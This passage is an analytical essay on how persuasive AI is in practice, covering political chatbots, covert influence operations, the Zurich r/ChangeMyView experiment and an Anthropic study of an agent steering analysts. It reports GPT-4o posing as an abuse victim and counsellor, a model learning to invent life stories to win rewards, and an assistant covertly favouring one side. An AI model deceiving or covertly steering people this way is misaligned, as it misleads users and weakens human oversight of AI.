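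This is weak evidence. Polls would already reflect the effects of ads that ran before people answered them, so they miss only later persuasion. Polls also go wrong for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. And nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

The likely effect is also too small to see in an election result. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that traditional campaigning costs about $100 for each voter it persuades. At that price, $187 million would persuade 1.9 million people, or less than 2% of the roughly 110 million who voted in the 2022 midterms. But the campaigns could have spent the same money on ads made by people, so AI's effect is only the improvement over those ads. If AI made the ads 6.7% more persuasive, matching the gain in clicks that Meta got from reinforcement learning, it would have won over about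 125,000 extra people nationwide, a small fraction of what a four-point polling error could hide.

The ads also tested a different skill than the laboratory contests did. An AI-made campaign video is still a one-way message, and static messages were initially less persuasive than conversations in the 2025 *Science* study.

### Influence operations without an audience

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert propaganda operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

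A state-backed operation is willing to lie and may have plenty of money, so its failure to find an audience supports the view that writing good text was never the main obstacle. However, the operations in the first report used much older models than the ones that beat the debaters. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and a successful one might be harder to catch because its posts would look like those of an ordinary popular account.

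The same problem affects Tadepalli's example from social media. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody measured whether they did. The accounts may also have had a different purpose, such as making the position look popular to politicians.

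### A forum that records changes of mind

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster publicly awards it a "delta", which is a signal of belief change that nobody had to pay for.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments written by GPT-4o in these discussions. Linch reports that the comments did better than those of about 98% of the forum's users. Eagleman (2026), in *when the bots came to debate*, says that the accounts went undetected for four months and that 17% of their attempts succeeded. The rate was 18% when the model was given a rough profile of the user, such as age, location and politics. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 22,600 comments of each kind, far more than researchers could plausibly post covertly, so the result doesn't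 establish that the profiles helped.

The people on the forum had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some of the AI's false claims were particularly harmful. It posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who had survived abuse might have taken comfort or advice from a counsellor who didn't exist. Researchers who recruit volunteers can correct false claims afterwards, but someone who read a covert comment and moved on may never learn the truth. The researchers who ran the forum study dropped it after a public backlash.

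Linch agrees that the test was unfair as well as unethical, but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. The lies make it harder to tell how good the arguments were, because a commenter who claims to have lived through something has an authority that an honest commenter may lack. A human willing to lie might have gained just as much from such claims.

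The test shows that AI persuasion can work on people who aren't paid to listen. But it avoided the obstacle that made the campaign chatbots fail, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView ask for replies and say they are open to changing their minds. Posters also give up nothing by awarding a delta, and may have returned to their old opinion a week later.

Deltas could still be useful for training, since a developer could fit a reward model to the forum's public record without deceiving anyone. But the reward would be seriously biased, because posters can't check a stranger's life story. A model trained on new deltas would learn to invent whichever life story won the most of them, much as the Old Bailey prosecutors learned to invent evidence.

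### Experts who had already chosen to use an AI

An Anthropic experiment studied people who relied on an AI to do their work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data on a fictional programme that advised farmers. The analysts worked with the coding agent Claude Code to recommend whether to expand or end the programme. To do this, they made four decisions that had more than one reasonable answer, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to count.

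For each decision, a coin flip the analysts didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, but was instructed to back down if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect if it had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who stated a preference before hearing the agent's case switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time if it agreed.

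The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. After adjusting for differences between the analysts, the gap was 17 points, and Herdağdelen and colleagues calculated a 6.9% chance of a result at least that strong if the agent's preference had no effect. According to Mediafax, the researchers' explanation is that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold for success. The agent could still affect those numbers through the earlier decisions.

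Few analysts seem to have noticed how much the agent had influenced them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) rightly presents the result as a problem for human oversight of AI, but it's less clear that the result shows great persuasive skill. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, objects that following a sound argument for a reasonable option doesn't mean giving up one's independence. The analysts had little to lose by going along with the agent, because both options were defensible and the programme was fictional. The experiment also didn't include a human colleague with the same secret preferences, who might have been just as influential.

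People also defer to AI when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. They did so much less often when an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

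### Attention, trust and firm opinions

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The low response to campaign texts fits the point about attention well, and so does an estimate by Chen and colleagues. Although AI messages cost almost nothing to produce, they found that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

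Skill still matters when attention is scarce, because the total effect is the number of people reached multiplied by the effect on each. Doubling a campaign's persuasiveness would help as much as doubling its response rate. But the response rate has much more room to grow. Raising it from 1.7% to 17% would multiply the total effect by ten. Better arguments couldn't do the same if people already move by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, because ten times that shift would exceed the scale.

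Distrust of AI can keep a conversation from starting. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 phone calls in five minutes. According to Diemer in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer. Campaigns can't always hide the AI to avoid this, because North Dakota and California require them to disclose it in the first message.

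Once people are in a conversation, knowing that they are talking to an AI can have the opposite effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued less when they thought it was an AI, apparently because they saw no chance of changing its mind, and they were more persuaded as a result. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. A campaign that labels its AI may therefore lose most of its audience but find the people who stay easier to persuade, while an AI-made ad gets no such benefit.

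Firm opinions also seem to explain part of the gap. In an experiment published in *Nature*, chatbots tried to change how 2,306 Americans felt about the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. CBS News reports that in conversations about policy, the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris and Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. Those effects are much smaller than the 9 to 13 points that models typically achieved on British policy issues, though the experiments differed in other ways.

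### How hard anyone has tried

In an estimate for the research organisation Forethought, Linch placed AI persuasion in the broad sense between the median human and the median professional. Linch holds this estimate with moderate uncertainty and bases it more on an overall impression of how little AI seems to be influencing people than on the experiments. It is a reasonable judgement about AI's present impact, but its accuracy as an estimate of what the models could do depends on how well people have tried to persuade with them.

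Linch gives a reason to think that tests can miss much of a model's ability. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView and paid people to rate them, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The same model reached the 98th percentile in the covert Zurich test. The tests differed in more than effort, since OpenAI used ratings, while the Zurich researchers used deltas and let the model invent a life story. Even so, the same model can evidently look much more or less persuasive depending on how people use it.

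Campaigns in 2026 weren't using their chatbots in the ways that had worked best in experiments. Tom Carroll, the founder of the chatbot company Convos, told CBS News that its agents discuss only what the campaign has loaded into them, such as speeches and its website. This makes embarrassing mistakes less likely, but it leaves the agent without most of the facts that make AI persuasive. Vector trained its agents in deep canvassing, which relies on long, empathetic listening. A similar approach had made models less persuasive in the 2025 *Science* study, although listening might still help keep a voter in the conversation.

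Few campaigns had much experience, either. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had signed up about half of the 100 it wanted for the midterms. Katie Harbath, who runs a political technology consultancy, said campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage". So the lack of visible results in 2026 is weak evidence about what a well-funded campaign could do after several elections of practice.

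### Replies are easy to count, but trust isn't

These chatbots failed to get people's attention, but a campaign could train a model on replies, which are one of the easiest rewards to collect. The phone system records each reply exactly, usually within a day, and the campaign doesn't have to pay the voter. To detect a rise in the response rate from 1.7% to 2%, a campaign would need to send each of two opening messages to about 32,000 people. Vector's 3 million texts would have been enough for 47 such comparisons. If response rates stay low, either nobody has trained on them seriously or people don't want political texts, however well written they are.

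However, training on replies would be biased, because an angry reply counts the same as a friendly one and a misleading message may get more answers than an honest one. KERA News interviewed a voter in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day, many of them like clickbait, and was "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats use technology, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it. Each campaign gets the full benefit of a text that grabs attention, but the resulting distrust hurts every campaign that texts the same voter later. A reward based on one campaign's replies would leave out most of that damage.

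Convos also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign). A developer could use these scores as a reward, but they are only estimates based on what the voter wrote. The developer would need to check them against surveys and a control group, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by starting conversations with people who already liked the candidate.

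Long-term trust is much harder to score. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 500 answers over a year, and the person then follows its advice on how to vote. It would be far harder than in a ten-minute chat to work out which answers led the person to follow that advice, and each person would supply only one reward a year. The developer could more easily count how often people come back, but people also come back out of habit or because a chatbot flatters them. A better measure would be to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot for six months and then test which version's advice they are more likely to follow, but this would allow only two rounds of training a year.

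An AI company may not need to train for trust directly, because people come to trust a tool that keeps being useful. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment let a coding assistant settle most of their judgement calls. A company whose assistant people already consult every day has the attention and trust that the campaign chatbots lacked. If such a company made its assistant favour one side, the effect would be hard to see from outside, since most of the analysts didn't mention the coding assistant even when researchers asked them to explain their choices.
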